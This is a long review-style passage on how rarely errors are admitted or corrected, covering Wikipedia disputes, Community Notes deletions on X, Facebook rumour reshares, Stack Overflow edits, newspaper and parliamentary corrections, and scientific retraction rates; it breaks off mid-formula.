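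A dispute that never reaches mediation has not necessarily been settled. *I Beg to Differ* introduced WikiDisputes, a collection of 7,425 talk-page conversations that contain disputes over content, which is also the source of the WikiTactics disputes. The researchers used it to predict which disagreements would go to mediation, which they treat as a sign that a discussion was unconstructive. This is a reasonable rough measure, but a dispute that ended because one editor gave up in disgust after two messages would still count as resolved between the editors.

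Editors who can't agree may also open a request for comment, which asks other community members for their views. Wikidata has these requests too, mostly about changes to policies and practices. Koutsiana and colleagues took 23 threads at random from its requests for comment and 23 from each of two other forums, where editors propose new types of data or ask for old ones to be deleted. One coder read all 69 threads and judged 21 of them controversial, including 12 of the 23 requests for comment.

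Thirteen of the 21 controversial threads (62%) ended without consensus, compared with 18 of the other 48 (38%). It makes sense that controversial threads would end this way more often, but the sample is small, and a gap this large would appear in roughly one sample in fifteen even if controversy made no difference. Koutsiana and colleagues don't report separate results for each forum, such as requests for comment.

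Based on the reported percentages, ten of the controversial threads were frozen with no consensus, eight ended in agreement, two were still open, and in one the community rejected the question as irrelevant. Some threads stayed inactive for months before an administrator closed them. When a thread is frozen, nobody has to concede, and whatever arrangement existed before the argument usually continues.

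Editors can reach consensus without anyone changing their mind. On Wikidata's community pages, editors often vote "support" or "oppose", and an uninvolved editor can close the discussion once a majority has formed, even if the losing side still believes it was right. In one controversial thread, 17 editors debated whether Find a Grave, a website whose users contribute information about burials, was an acceptable source for dates of death. They reached a consensus on policy after 73 posts over six months, but several of them may still have disagreed with it.

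The coder also gave each participant a role. 46% were "rebels", who argued hard for their own position and tried to win others over. 25% were "loners", who made one or two sensible contributions and did not return. 8% were "followers", the category that would include anyone who changed their opinion because of another editor. Koutsiana and colleagues add that followers had not necessarily changed their minds, and often just cited someone else's argument when voting. The share of participants who visibly gave way was therefore probably well below 8%.

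Of the coder's labels, 47% were arguments against a proposal or idea and 15% were arguments in favour, partly because the coder labelled arguments only in controversial threads. Koutsiana and colleagues compare these figures with those for a group of software developers in another study, who had 46% agreement and 13% disagreement in discussions that had not been selected for controversy.

### What it means when a revert stands

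In the bridge example, the second editor restores 1932, and the first never changes the date again. A researcher who has only the edit history has to decide whether the first editor accepted this as a correction.

There is a good case that the first editor's silence means acceptance. Restoring 1931 would take a few seconds, so an editor who still believed the date and cared about it would probably do so, or at least complain on the talk page. The second editor may have cited a source in the edit summary, and one good source is often enough to settle a date. An editor who had simply made a mistake would have nothing left to fix, because the article already has the right year again, and nobody expects an apology. On this view, silence is a normal way to accept a correction on Wikipedia, and the shortage of written admissions makes editors look more stubborn than they are.

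The case for exhaustion is at least as strong when the dispute is about wording, emphasis or policy. No single source can settle these questions, so the more persistent editor has an advantage. Wikipedia also forbids editors to make more than three reverts to the same page within 24 hours, so an editor who reaches the limit has to stop, whatever they believe. The loners on Wikidata, who make a reasonable argument and disappear, show that many people will not stay for a long discussion. Some editors never return to the article, so they don't know that someone has reverted them.

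Friendly words on the talk page don't reliably show whether an editor has backed down. In *WikiTalkEdit*, Jaidka, Ceolin and colleagues matched short talk-page exchanges with the participants' edits to the articles under discussion. Positive emotion and first-person pronouns predicted that a contributor would become more positive in tone, but not how the contributor would edit. An editor might thank a critic and then restore the disputed sentence, or reply angrily but leave the correction in place.

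An editor who lets a revert stand has more likely accepted it if it corrected a plain factual error with a source. After a long dispute about style or policy, the editor has more likely tired of arguing. The editor has not admitted an error in either case, so a standing revert should count only as an edit that its author did not defend further. Counting all such reverts as admissions would make Wikipedia's editors look far more willing to say they were wrong than they appear to be on talk pages.

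An editor's later edits could provide better evidence of whether they accepted a correction. If the editor who wrote 1931 later corrected that date in a related article, such as a list of the city's bridges, they had almost certainly accepted the new date. If they added 1931 to the list instead, they had given up on one page without changing their mind. Wikipedia keeps every account's edits, so researchers could check this for many reverts, but only when the editor writes about the same subject again.

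## Do people withdraw false posts and answers once they are corrected?

Most people leave a false post up even after a public correction. In a large study of X (formerly Twitter), authors deleted about one in six of the posts that carried a correction note, and some would have deleted them without the note. The best evidence is about deletions because they are much easier to count than admissions. Deletions also reflect authors' own decisions better than Wikipedia's edit histories do, because critics on social media can't rewrite someone else's post.

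### The self-correcting crowd

Social media users sometimes act as a "self-correcting crowd" by clearing up a false rumour among themselves. Arif, Robinson and colleagues (2017) examined such corrections in *A Closer Look at the Self-Correcting Crowd*. A crowd can correct itself without anyone taking back a claim. If twenty people post that a tiger has escaped from the local zoo, and forty others reply that it is still in its cage, later readers will probably learn the truth even if none of the first twenty admits the error.

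Crowds often fail to meet even this looser standard. In *Political rumoring on Twitter during the 2012 US presidential election*, Shin, Jian and colleagues (2016) tracked 330,538 tweets about political rumours and found that Twitter helped people spread false information among like-minded followers but rarely worked as a "self-correcting market".

The American Press Institute's *How false information spreads and gets corrected on Twitter* surveyed people who used Twitter for news. Of those who had come across a false tweet, 43% said that a later tweet from the same source, correcting the mistake, had alerted them. This is a share of readers, so it doesn't show how often sources correct their false tweets. One news organisation with a million followers could account for many of these answers by correcting itself, while a thousand people who never corrected anything would barely affect the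 result.

Sixteen percent of the Twitter news users said they had posted or retweeted something they later discovered was false. The share who had spread something false must be higher, since people who never found out could not report it.

### Facebook reshares with a fact-check link

Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Rumor Cascades*, looked for Facebook comments that challenged a post by linking to Snopes, a website that investigates rumours. They collected 249,035 such comments, posted in July and August 2013 under photos or reshares of photos. From these they identified 16,672 cascades, each made up of an original photo and all its reshares, with about 62 million shares in total.

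Users were 4.4 times as likely to delete a reshare of a false rumour if the reshare had received a Snopes link (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 5.2). Even so, within 28 days they had deleted fewer than one in five of the reshares that received a link, according to a chart in the paper.

Friggeri and colleagues compared reshares of the same rumour, so differences in how embarrassing the rumours were cannot fully explain the result. But they could not rule out differences between users. One of the largest gaps was for a rumour about photos of Trayvon Martin, the teenager whose killing led to a widely followed criminal trial. People who received a link to the article about this rumour may have deleted their post to end a quarrel with friends who disagreed with them about the whole case.

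Users were also more likely to delete linked reshares of rumours that were only partly false or that Snopes could not settle. One such rumour involved a photo of two young men hanging a small dog, usually posted with an appeal to help identify the men. Snopes reported that the photo came from Malaysia, and Friggeri and colleagues suggest users may have realised that neither they nor their friends could help. Someone who deleted the photo for this reason was not withdrawing a false claim.

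Friggeri and colleagues estimate that only about 1 in 290 shares of a false rumour received a Snopes link. If so, even if reshares with a link were deleted 4.4 times as often as those without, roughly 98% of the deleted reshares would never have received one. Users deleted these for other reasons, or after a challenge that did not mention Snopes.

Written corrections can be rarer still. In 2011 Facebook users copied and pasted a hoax claiming that the site was about to charge for access. The hoax appeared in 12.7 million posts, while messages debunking it appeared in only about 5,000. Even if all of these came from people who had earlier spread the hoax, that would be only about one correction for every 2,500 copies of it. This count would miss people who corrected themselves in their own words, but there would have to be a great many of them to close the gap.

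### How a Community Note appears on X

X lets volunteers attach corrections to other people's posts through Community Notes. A contributor proposes a note, and other contributors rate how helpful it is. The system gives a high score to notes that appeal to people who have disagreed in past ratings, which makes it harder for one political side to get a note displayed by itself. X displays the note under the post if its score reaches 0.40. Until then, only contributors can see it.

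X has also allowed AI accounts to write notes since late 2025, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. People rate these notes through the same process as notes written by humans.

Most notes never become public, and those that do usually arrive late. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found that X had displayed only 10.1% of the notes in their sample. Half of the displayed notes appeared more than 18 hours after the post, but the average post received half of its first 36 hours' reposts within about six hours.

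By the time a note appears on a post, the person who wrote the post has usually heard the objection already. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites an analysis of over 2.2 million posts in which 99.3% of misleading posts drew debunking replies within two hours. Some people may delete their posts then. Those whose posts are still up when the note appears have mostly ignored or rejected at least one challenge, so the note's effect is that of a more prominent correction rather than a first one.

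### How many deletions a note causes

In Chuai and colleagues' 2024 sample, authors deleted 17.3% of the posts with displayed notes and 9.8% of the posts whose notes stayed hidden. This comparison alone can't show that displaying notes causes deletions, because the posts with displayed notes may have been more clearly false and had also spread further, with a median of 432 reposts against 258.

The 2026 version of the study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, deals with this by using the cut-off at 0.40, in a method called regression discontinuity design. A note that scores 0.40 is hardly better than one that scores 0.38, and the posts they are attached to should be about equally misleading, but X displays only the higher-scoring note. If the share of deleted posts jumps at exactly 0.40, the public display is the most likely cause,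 whereas a gradual rise with the score may only mean that worse posts get better notes.

Chuai and colleagues found that the odds that an author had deleted the post were 94.3% higher when X displayed the note (99% confidence interval 61% to 134%). X did not tell the researchers when each author had deleted a post, so some deletions may have come before the note. But those deletions should be about equally common just above and just below the cut-off, so they are unlikely to explain the increase. There was no similar increase in posts that disappeared because X had suspended the account or the author had made it private, so X is unlikely to have caused the extra deletions by removing posts itself.

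Odds are not the same as probability, so a 94.3% increase does not mean that deletion became almost twice as likely. The odds are

odds = p / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of deletion. If p is 9.8% without a public note, the odds are 0.109. Raising them by 94.3% gives 0.211, which corresponds to a probability of 17.4%. The note would therefore add between seven and eight deletions per hundred posts.

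Another team used the same cut-off and found a smaller effect. Among 264,600 posts from the summer of 2024 and from January and February 2025, authors were 32% more likely to delete a post with a public note than one with a hidden note, according to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?*. From the same starting rate of 9.8%, this would add about three deletions per hundred posts. The two studies cover different periods and the second team's starting rate may have been different, so three to eight extra deletions per hundred is a reasonable but imprecise range.

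The second team also tracked roughly when posts disappeared. Every day, they downloaded the public data on notes and used an automated tool to find which posts had gone since the day before (Levitt, 2024, *Study: Community Notes on X could be key to curbing misinformation*). They found that, among the posts that authors eventually deleted, those that received a public note sooner also disappeared sooner.

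Still, the 2024 figures imply that about three-quarters of the deleted posts never had a public note, because far more posts had hidden notes than displayed ones. Replies may have persuaded some users to delete these posts, and others may have done so for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

### Deleting a post is not admitting an error

Suppose a user posts that a city has closed its main railway station, and a note explains that the station is open. If the user deletes the post, the note disappears with it. Followers who believed the claim receive no correction, and later readers see no sign that the user made the claim or gave it up. If the user instead replies "I was wrong, the station is open", the error and the change of mind both stay on the page, as they do when someone gives a delta on ChangeMyView.

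Gao, Zhang and Rui call deletion "voluntary retraction" in *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?*, the source of the 32% figure. Huaxia Rui told the University of Rochester that retracting a post is "like admitting their mistakes or wrongdoing". The comparison is fair in that the author gives up the claim either way. But the team found that concern for reputation and perceived social pressure were the main reasons notes led to deletions, and that verified users were particularly quick to delete. People who want to protect their reputation have more reason to remove a mistake from view than to write an admission, which would keep it there.

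Deleting a false post can be more responsible than leaving it up and correcting it in a reply. A post that stays up can keep spreading, and people who see a screenshot or a repost may never see the reply. A careful author might delete the post and then publish a separate admission, but the studies of X would count this author the same as one who deleted the post and said nothing. They would count an author who left the post up and admitted the mistake in a reply as not having withdrawn it. The share of deleted posts is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of authors who admit an error.

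### What corrected users do next

If people deleted posts because they had become more careful about accuracy, their later posts should be more accurate. The evidence so far suggests that public correction does little to improve later posts and may sometimes do harm.

Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021), in *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, ran a field experiment with 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. They considered whether a correction from another user might make people pay more attention to accuracy, or might make them defensive or turn their attention to social concerns. The results favoured the second possibility. Scire (2021), in *Someone wrong on the internet?*, reports that the results in the 24 hours after a correction "were not encouraging". One of the researchers told MIT News that corrected users retweeted lower-quality news with a stronger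 partisan slant, and used more toxic language in their retweets.

The harm appeared in people's retweets, but the corrections did not affect the posts they wrote themselves. This may be because people retweet quickly and with little thought, so a moment of irritation affects retweets more than original posts. The experiment can't show how often the users admitted their mistake, because it measured what they shared afterwards.

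A much larger study of Community Notes also found no improvement in original posts. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared. It compared the change in each account's posting with that among accounts whose posts had received only hidden notes. After their first public note, accounts posted about as much as before, with an estimated change of −0.1% (95% confidence interval −2.7% to +2.6%).

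Chuai and colleagues also used a GPT model to classify posts as misleading or not. In the four days after the first note, the number of misleading posts rose by an estimated 3.8% (confidence interval −0.7% to +8.4%). The rise could easily be chance, but a fall of more than 1% is unlikely. Posting rose by 10.2% after the note among the quarter of accounts that had been the most misleading before it. Their misleading posts seem to have increased too, by 8.3% over four weeks, although this increase was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons they had made.

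Authors who deleted the noted post did not differ detectably from those who kept it in how much they posted afterwards. This is only weak evidence that deleters had learned nothing, since someone can post just as often and be more careful. However, about 36% of the corrected accounts had notes on more than one post, and these accounts received 76% of all the corrections.

Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Crowdsourced Fact-Checking Affect Audience and Author Responses?*, found that authors posted less after receiving a note, unlike in the other study. But the quality of their posts did not change significantly, so both studies suggest that notes do not make authors more accurate.

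For the doctoral thesis *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?*, the sociologist Manon Berriche studied how French users react to false news, combining data from Twitter and Facebook with online observation and interviews. Users often kept some critical distance from dubious claims. Some wrote cautiously, and others interrupted a conversation to disagree or correct someone. These interventions rarely started a real debate and more often produced "dialogues of the deaf" among a small number of very active users.

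Friggeri and colleagues found that some Facebook users who passed on a lucky-calendar rumour added a disclaimer, such as "Don't know whether to believe this, but here goes". Like Wikipedia editors who hedge, these users had little to retract if someone corrected them.

### Corrected answers on Stack Overflow

Programmers on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow can correct an answer without deleting it. Other users point out problems in comments, and the author or someone else can then edit the answer. *Towards Better Answers* (2024) gives an example in which a commenter warned that a piece of code would go into an infinite loop for anyone with more than 100 topics to list. The answer's code changed after the comment.

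Programming answers are easier to correct than political arguments. Anyone can run the code to see whether it works, and an author who fixes an answer keeps it and any credit it has earned. Programmers are therefore probably less reluctant to fix a bug than people on X are to delete a political post.

It is hard to tell how often critical comments lead to edits, because an edit that follows a comment may be unrelated to it, and a comment may ask for something other than a correction. In *RAG-Reflect*, Shanto (2026) credits Soni and Nadi with introducing the idea of "comment-induced updates", edits that users make because of a comment, and describes detecting which comments motivate edits as an open challenge.

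The number of edits gives only a loose upper limit on corrections. *SOTorrent* (2018), a dataset that reconstructs how Stack Overflow posts changed over time, shows that users had edited 13.9 million posts at least once, or 36.1% of all posts. Edited posts had more comments than unedited ones. But the total includes questions as well as answers, and 44.1% of the edits changed only one line. Users may also make some edits more to earn rewards than to correct errors. *On Using Stack Overflow Comment-Edit Pairs to recommend code maintenance changes* (2020) describes earlier research that found bursts of edits, mostly fixes to typos and formatting, on days when the site awarded badges.

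Counting only edits made soon after a comment would still include many that were not corrections. *SOTorrent* describes a random sample of 25 posts that were edited within ten minutes after a comment. In 14 cases the comment was a clarifying question, so at most 11 of the comments could have pointed out a flaw. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate for the whole site.

Even when a comment leads to a correction, the answer may not mention it. In the infinite-loop example, a later reader would find working code above a warning about a bug it no longer has. The comment shows that there was an error, but in the critic's words, not the author's. The author could mark the correction by adding "Edit: fixed the loop, thanks" or admit the error by adding "my first version was wrong."

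These notices may be fairly common, because programmers seldom change a post's code without also changing its text. In *SOTorrent*, only 6.1% of cases involved a change to the code alone. But the new text could just as well explain the corrected code without mentioning the old version. Finding out how often authors say they were wrong would require reading what they added.

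## How often do newspapers and politicians correct the record?

In the best study of newspapers, ten American dailies published corrections for fewer than 2% of the stories in which a source had found a factual error. No comparable rate exists for politicians, because nobody keeps a list of all their false statements. But the UK parliament publishes its members' formal corrections, and fact-checkers report how many corrections they obtain.

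An editor usually issues a newspaper correction on the paper's behalf, and the reporter may never say anything. The correction is therefore not quite an admission by the person who wrote the article.

### Maier's study of ten newspapers

Scott Maier sampled stories from ten metropolitan newspapers, including the Miami Herald, the Philadelphia Inquirer and the San Jose Mercury News. According to Slate, researchers started on an arbitrary date and clipped every locally produced, bylined story from the front page and the metro, business and lifestyle sections, leaving out sports, columns, opinion pieces and reviews. They stopped at 400 stories per paper, except for the Inquirer and the Detroit Free Press, where they stopped at 200 each, for a total of 3,600.

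The researchers then sent a questionnaire to one main source named in each story, and about 69% replied. These roughly 2,480 people reported 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories, so about half of the stories they reviewed had at least one. The newspapers had published corrections for 23 of the flawed stories:

23 / 1,220 = 1.9%

No paper corrected more than 4.2% of its flawed stories. A paper with 400 stories in the study would have had about 136 flawed ones on average, and 4.2% of those is five or six. These counts are too small to show which of the ten papers was the most scrupulous.

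Newspapers can't correct errors they don't know about, so their response to complaints is a fairer test. Of the sources who found errors, 130 said they had told the newspaper, and four of their stories received a correction.

| Flawed stories | Number | Corrected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,220 | 23 | 1.9% |
| Source had told the newspaper | 130 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Source had not | 1,090 | 19 | 1.7% |

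Complaining seems to have nearly doubled the chance of a correction, but the difference could easily be luck. If complaints made no difference at all, four or more of the 23 corrections would still fall among the 130 stories complained about more than a fifth of the time. With so few cases, the true correction rate after a complaint could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%.

In a later article for Nieman Reports, Maier says that 97% of the factual errors "reported to 10 daily newspapers" went uncorrected. This matches the 130 stories whose sources had complained, of which 126 (96.9%) received no correction. The better-known figure of 98% is for all 1,220 flawed stories.

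Some accounts also confuse the number of flawed stories with the number of errors. Newswatch's *New revelation* (2007) refers to 1,220 errors, but that was the number of flawed stories, which contained more than twice as many errors. If each of the 23 corrections fixed only one error, the newspapers corrected 0.9% of the errors.

### How far to trust the 2%

Maier assumed that the sources were right about the facts, but reporters often disagree with them. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reviews earlier research in which sources found errors in nearly half of all articles, while reporters, especially younger ones, often insisted their work was accurate. In a US survey of 14 newspapers, eight of which were also in Maier's correction study, sources reported misquotation more often than any other factual error, in 21% of stories. A reporter whose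 notes support the quotation has a good reason to refuse a correction.

The correction rate would be low even if many of the sources were mistaken. If half of the 1,220 stories had contained no error, and all the corrections were for the other half, the newspapers would have corrected 3.8% of their flawed stories. There is also some evidence that sources don't greatly exaggerate how often stories contain errors. Porlezza and colleagues cite an Irish study in which researchers checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found errors in 29, or 54%. The sample is small and from another country, but the error rate is close to what American sources report.

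The size of the errors matters more. Sources in the US survey rated factual errors at 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major), and misspellings at 1.9. Maier agrees that newspapers need not correct every error. If only one flawed story in ten had an error worth correcting, and every correction was for one of these stories, the correction rate would be 23 out of 122, or 19%. Even on these generous assumptions, about four in five of the stories with important errors would go uncorrected.

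Trivial errors are a weaker explanation for the 3% rate among complaints, because people who contacted the newspaper presumably thought the error mattered. But it is unclear whether they all asked for a correction. Slate says they did, while Maier's own article says only that they had informed the newspaper. Someone who mentioned a wrong job title to a reporter at the end of a phone call might count as having informed the paper without expecting a printed correction.

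About one source in ten told the newspaper about an error. Many of the others thought the error too small to matter, but some thought a correction would do little good or feared that the paper would retaliate. Newspapers could also lose complaints. In 2009 the Washington Post's ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests, a few dating from 2004. Yet most American editors and reporters in surveys believed that a correction "always" follows a detected error.

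Individual journalists have little reason to push for corrections. Porlezza and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would benefit from cooperating but each person does better by not cooperating. A reporter who corrects every mistake may look less accurate than colleagues who make just as many but don't correct them.

### The same questionnaire in Switzerland and Italy

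Porlezza and colleagues sent similar questionnaires to sources in 1,000 Swiss and 1,000 Italian stories from five regional newspapers in each country, and compared the answers with those from the US survey.

| | Share of sources who replied | Stories with a factual error | Average severity (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 50% | 60% | 2.5 |
| Italy | 15% | 52% | 2.7 |
| United States | 68% | 48% | 2.8 |

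Swiss sources reported more errors than American sources but rated them as less serious. They may have been less willing to overlook small slips, so the Swiss papers were not necessarily less accurate. The Italian figure is weak evidence because only 154 people replied, and people who had found an error may have been more likely to reply.

This replication supports Maier's finding that errors are common, but it did not count corrections. Porlezza and colleagues report that Swiss and Italian newspapers didn't have corrections columns, so they probably corrected an even smaller share of their errors than American newspapers did. Porlezza told Poynter (2012) that the Tages-Anzeiger in Zurich had since added a form to its online articles for readers to report errors.

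No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Maier's method, which used questionnaires to ask sources about errors in stories and then checked whether the newspapers had published corrections. The 2% rate is therefore for American regional newspapers of about two decades ago. Online publishing has since made it much easier to add a correction to a story or to change the story without telling anyone.

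### Counting published corrections

The number of corrections a newspaper publishes is a poor guide to its accuracy. According to Maier's figures, reported in Slate, the New York Times published an average of one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. By then the paper had started to invite complaints by email and through a free phone line, which probably explains much of the increase. Similarly, after the US radio network NPR adopted a stricter policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as in the previous two years.

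iMediaEthics' *3,500 Corrections for NYTimes in 2011, says Public Editor* gives the total in its title, which works out at between nine and ten a day. Suppose that the paper published 150 staff-written stories a day and that half of them contained an error, as in Maier's sample. It would then have corrected about 13% of its flawed stories. The figure of 150 is only a guess, but even if it is far too high, the paper would have left most of its flawed stories uncorrected.

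NPR was posting about 100 corrections a month by 2018, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Plan To Reduce NPR Corrections Misses Target* (2018). The editor responsible for NPR's standards called this "unacceptable" and set a goal of halving the number of mistakes. Targets like this are risky if managers measure mistakes by counting corrections, because staff can also meet them by correcting fewer mistakes.

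*An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) examined 234 corrections from the morning and evening editions of the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei, published between 2020 and 2023. If these were all the corrections Nikkei printed in that period, it averaged about 59 a year, one-sixtieth of the New York Times total for 2011. The study can't show how the two newspapers compare in accuracy, because it includes only errors that Nikkei had already corrected.

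### What corrections say and leave out

Newspapers mostly correct small, separate facts. In the Nikkei collection, 121 corrections concerned a word, such as a name, and 79 concerned a number, date or unit, such as "per barrel" written instead of "per gallon". Only 30 corrections (13%) concerned a phrase that couldn't be fixed by replacing a single word.

Small errors may be more common, and they are also easier to admit. Philip Corbett, the standards editor of the New York Times, said in the Columbia Journalism Review column *New York Times public editor* (2020) that it is usually easy to establish that the paper wrote "Wednesday" instead of "Tuesday". When a story is unfair or leaves a false impression, the paper may instead publish an editor's note, which can take days or months.

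One of the column's examples is a front-page story from May 2019, which said that Joe Biden had gone to Kyiv in March 2016 and threatened to withhold $1 billion in loan guarantees unless Ukraine's leaders dismissed a prosecutor. On 2 October, Glenn Kessler of the Washington Post pointed out that the visit took place in December 2015. He also argued that the demand was part of a long international campaign, not a sudden ultimatum.

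The Times published a correction on 16 November, seven hours after Kessler posted a widely shared series of complaints on Twitter. A spokesperson said that, as far as the paper knew, nobody there had seen the earlier criticism. The correction changed the date but did not address Kessler's objection to the story of an ultimatum. It resembles a partial concession in an online debate, though the date was a real error and the Times admitted it.

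A reporter may also admit an error without the article being corrected. In October 2019 the Times reporter Rukmini Callimachi wrote about receipts that seemed to show payments by Islamic State to members of a rival group. After experts objected, Callimachi tweeted a correction saying that the group had announced its existence in February 2018, not 2017. The Times later added an editor's note about doubts over the documents and corrected the number of receipts that one expert had reviewed. But eight months later the article still described payments to the group's members from early 2017, without mentioning the date in Callimachi's tweet.

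Even a prompt correction may not tell readers who made the mistake or why. Zohar Kampf and Efrat Daskal studied nearly 1,500 corrections from Israel's Yedioth Ahronoth, USA Today and Britain's Daily Express. Poynter (2014) reports that the vast majority did not name the person or role responsible, and few gave a cause. Any sign of responsibility was usually in a headline such as "Corrections" rather than in the text. At least 79% of each paper's corrections made both the mistake and the right information reasonably clear, but 6% to 21%, depending on the paper, made "no sense".

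*Forget the Error* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2007) describes a study by Michael Bugeja and Jane Peterson that found similar gaps in 600 corrections from 70 newspapers. The newspapers said when the error had happened in only 30% of the corrections, rarely explained how it had happened, and almost never said what they would do to prevent another one. The three newspapers Kampf and Daskal studied were better at identifying when the original error had appeared. Bugeja and Peterson took their corrections from a website's yearly compilation, which may have favoured unusual or badly written ones.

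Some newspapers have printed readers' complaints about errors without answering them. Appelman and Hettinga, in *Errors, Requests, Apologies…*, searched the archives of one American college newspaper and found 95 corrections from 1968 to 2019, or about two a year, although several years of issues were missing. In the early years, the paper printed readers' letters under headings such as "Request for correction" but added no reply showing whether the editors agreed. One reader complained in 1969 that the paper had changed "apolitical control" to "a political control", reversing the article's meaning. The first apology appeared in 1992.

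### Silent changes to online articles

An editor can replace a false sentence online without publishing a correction. Journalists call this "scrubbing", which can include removing a whole story. Appelman and Hettinga cite 2007 research by Maier that found newspapers often changed online mistakes without publishing an explicit correction.

Outsiders can detect many of these changes by saving copies of an article and comparing them. Activists have done this since at least 2006, according to *NewsEdits* (2021), a technical report on a collection of article histories. The website NewsDiffs drew attention in 2012 by tracking changes at the New York Times, CNN and Politico.

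For *NewsEdits*, Spangher, Ren and colleagues (2022) gathered 4.6 million versions of 1.2 million articles from 22 news outlets, covering 2006 to 2021. They matched the sentences in each version with those in the next and classed 17.6% of sentences as edited, 6.8% as added and 3.6% as deleted.

Most of these changes were probably not corrections of errors. For example, a news site might report that a fire killed two people and later change the number to four. The first version may have been true when it appeared, if two of the injured later died in hospital, or false from the start, if the reporter misread a police statement. A program that only compared the sentences could not distinguish the two cases.

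Spangher and colleagues checked whether edits changed the events in a sentence. In a sample of 432,329 edited sentences, 43.5% described an event, and 37.1% of those described a different event after the edit. About 16% of edited sentences therefore changed what the article said had happened. At that rate, the whole collection would contain roughly 4.3 million such sentences. If 1% of these edits replaced an error without a notice, there would be about 43,000 silent corrections. The 1% is invented, so this is not an estimate, but it shows that silent corrections could be numerous even if they make up a tiny share of edits.

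To find the real number, researchers would have to separate corrections from updates and then check each corrected article for a notice. *The MediaSpin Dataset* (2024), a collection of edited headlines, mentions that newsrooms also change headlines because of legal pressure or to attract more readers. Even an unannounced change to an old story may therefore have nothing to do with a factual error.

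### Corrections in the UK parliament

Politicians in the House of Commons can correct themselves in Hansard, the official report of debates. In October 2023, the House agreed to extend the formal procedure for this from ministers to all members. Bob Seely, then an MP, explains the change in *Procedure Committee report on correcting the record*.

These notices can appear within days. Hansard's *Written Corrections* (2025) for 22 October includes one from the employment minister, Diana Johnson, about a debate on menopause, and another from Jeremy Corbyn, who was not a minister, about a debate held two days earlier. Hansard for 1 December includes one from Jim McMahon about a statement made four days earlier.

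A written correction in Hansard is closer to an admission than most newspaper corrections are, because the politician who made the statement submits it under their own name. It doesn't have to include an apology or an explanation. MPs can also correct themselves aloud in the chamber through a point of order. In Hansard's *Point of Order* (2026), an MP says "I misspoke", explains that James Dyson had not made comments the MP had attributed to him, and apologises to Dyson and the House. A researcher who counted only written corrections would miss this, even though it is a much clearer admission of error.

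A yearly count of written corrections would not show what share of their errors MPs admit, because they make a vast number of factual claims and nobody checks them all. The count could also rise because more members can now submit corrections, just as the New York Times published more corrections after it made complaining easier.

### What happens when fact-checkers ask for a correction

Fact-checkers offer a better way to measure how politicians respond to a challenge, because they investigate a claim before asking for a correction. The British charity Full Fact regularly sends such requests, and its *Annual Review 2025* reports that leading politicians, major broadcasters, newspapers and others corrected or clarified 74 claims that year. This was 23% more than in 2024, which implies about 60 in 2024.

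Full Fact also published at least 643 fact checks in 2025. Dividing 74 by 643 gives 11.5%, but this is not the success rate of its requests, because some fact checks concern posts by anonymous users, whom it may have no practical way to ask. The success rate would be 49% if it had asked for corrections to 150 claims, and 15% if it had asked for 500.

A single error can also lead to many corrections. Full Fact investigated a claim that the UK has the 12th largest "female health gap" in the world. According to its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025*, the libraries of both houses of parliament, the Scottish government, the Lancet, the BMJ, MPs and many others then issued corrections. Counting each correction separately would overstate how many different errors institutions admit, because they had all repeated the same one. An institution can also correct a statistic it copied more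 easily than a politician can withdraw a claim central to an argument.

Some politicians don't answer at all. Full Fact's *Corrections secured, but more needed* describes what the charity does when ministers don't respond, beginning with claims by Stephen Kinnock and John Healey. The charity attaches fact checks to the original claims on social media, or alerts broadcasters to mistakes made on their channels. These steps may give the public the right information, but they aren't admissions by the minister, who hasn't withdrawn the claim.

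## How often are scientific papers retracted, and who withdraws them?

Journals have retracted about 3 in every 10,000 papers published between 1992 and 2021. The rate for recent papers is several times higher, partly because publishers now withdraw suspect papers in bulk. Only a small share of retractions, perhaps one in ten, happen because authors reported an honest mistake.

### The notices a journal can issue

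Journals have more ways to handle errors than a newspaper's corrections column. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) describes withdrawal, correction, retraction and removal as separate actions, and editors can also publish an expression of concern.

| Notice | When a journal uses it | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Before publication, to stop a paper from appearing | The authors |
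| Correction | To fix a minor error | The authors or the journal |
| Expression of concern | When there are serious doubts but no verdict | The editor |
| Retraction | When readers should no longer rely on the paper | The authors, the editor or the publisher |
| Removal | In the most severe cases, to take the paper off the website | The publisher |

Many journals use "corrigendum" for a correction of the authors' mistake and "erratum" for a correction of the journal's mistake. Publishers occasionally reverse a retraction. Oppenlaender counted 98 reinstatements at ten publishers, 86 of them at Elsevier.

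A retracted paper normally stays online with a clear mark on it, but a removed one is taken down. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists, keeps removed works in a "dark archive" that the public can't see. A paper may also be removed for reasons other than error. In August 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) reported that a New Zealand journal had deleted a paper because of potential harm to Māori.

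### The retraction rate

*The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) found about 31,000 retracted works among 107 million published from 1992 to 2021, or 2.9 per 10,000. It combined OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, with the database that most studies of retractions use. The news site Retraction Watch built that database, and the non-profit Crossref acquired it in 2023.

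The rate rose steeply over those 30 years. Venturini and colleagues assigned each retraction to the year the paper appeared, and found that the share of papers that journals eventually retracted grew exponentially:

i(t) = i₀ e^(g(t − t₀))

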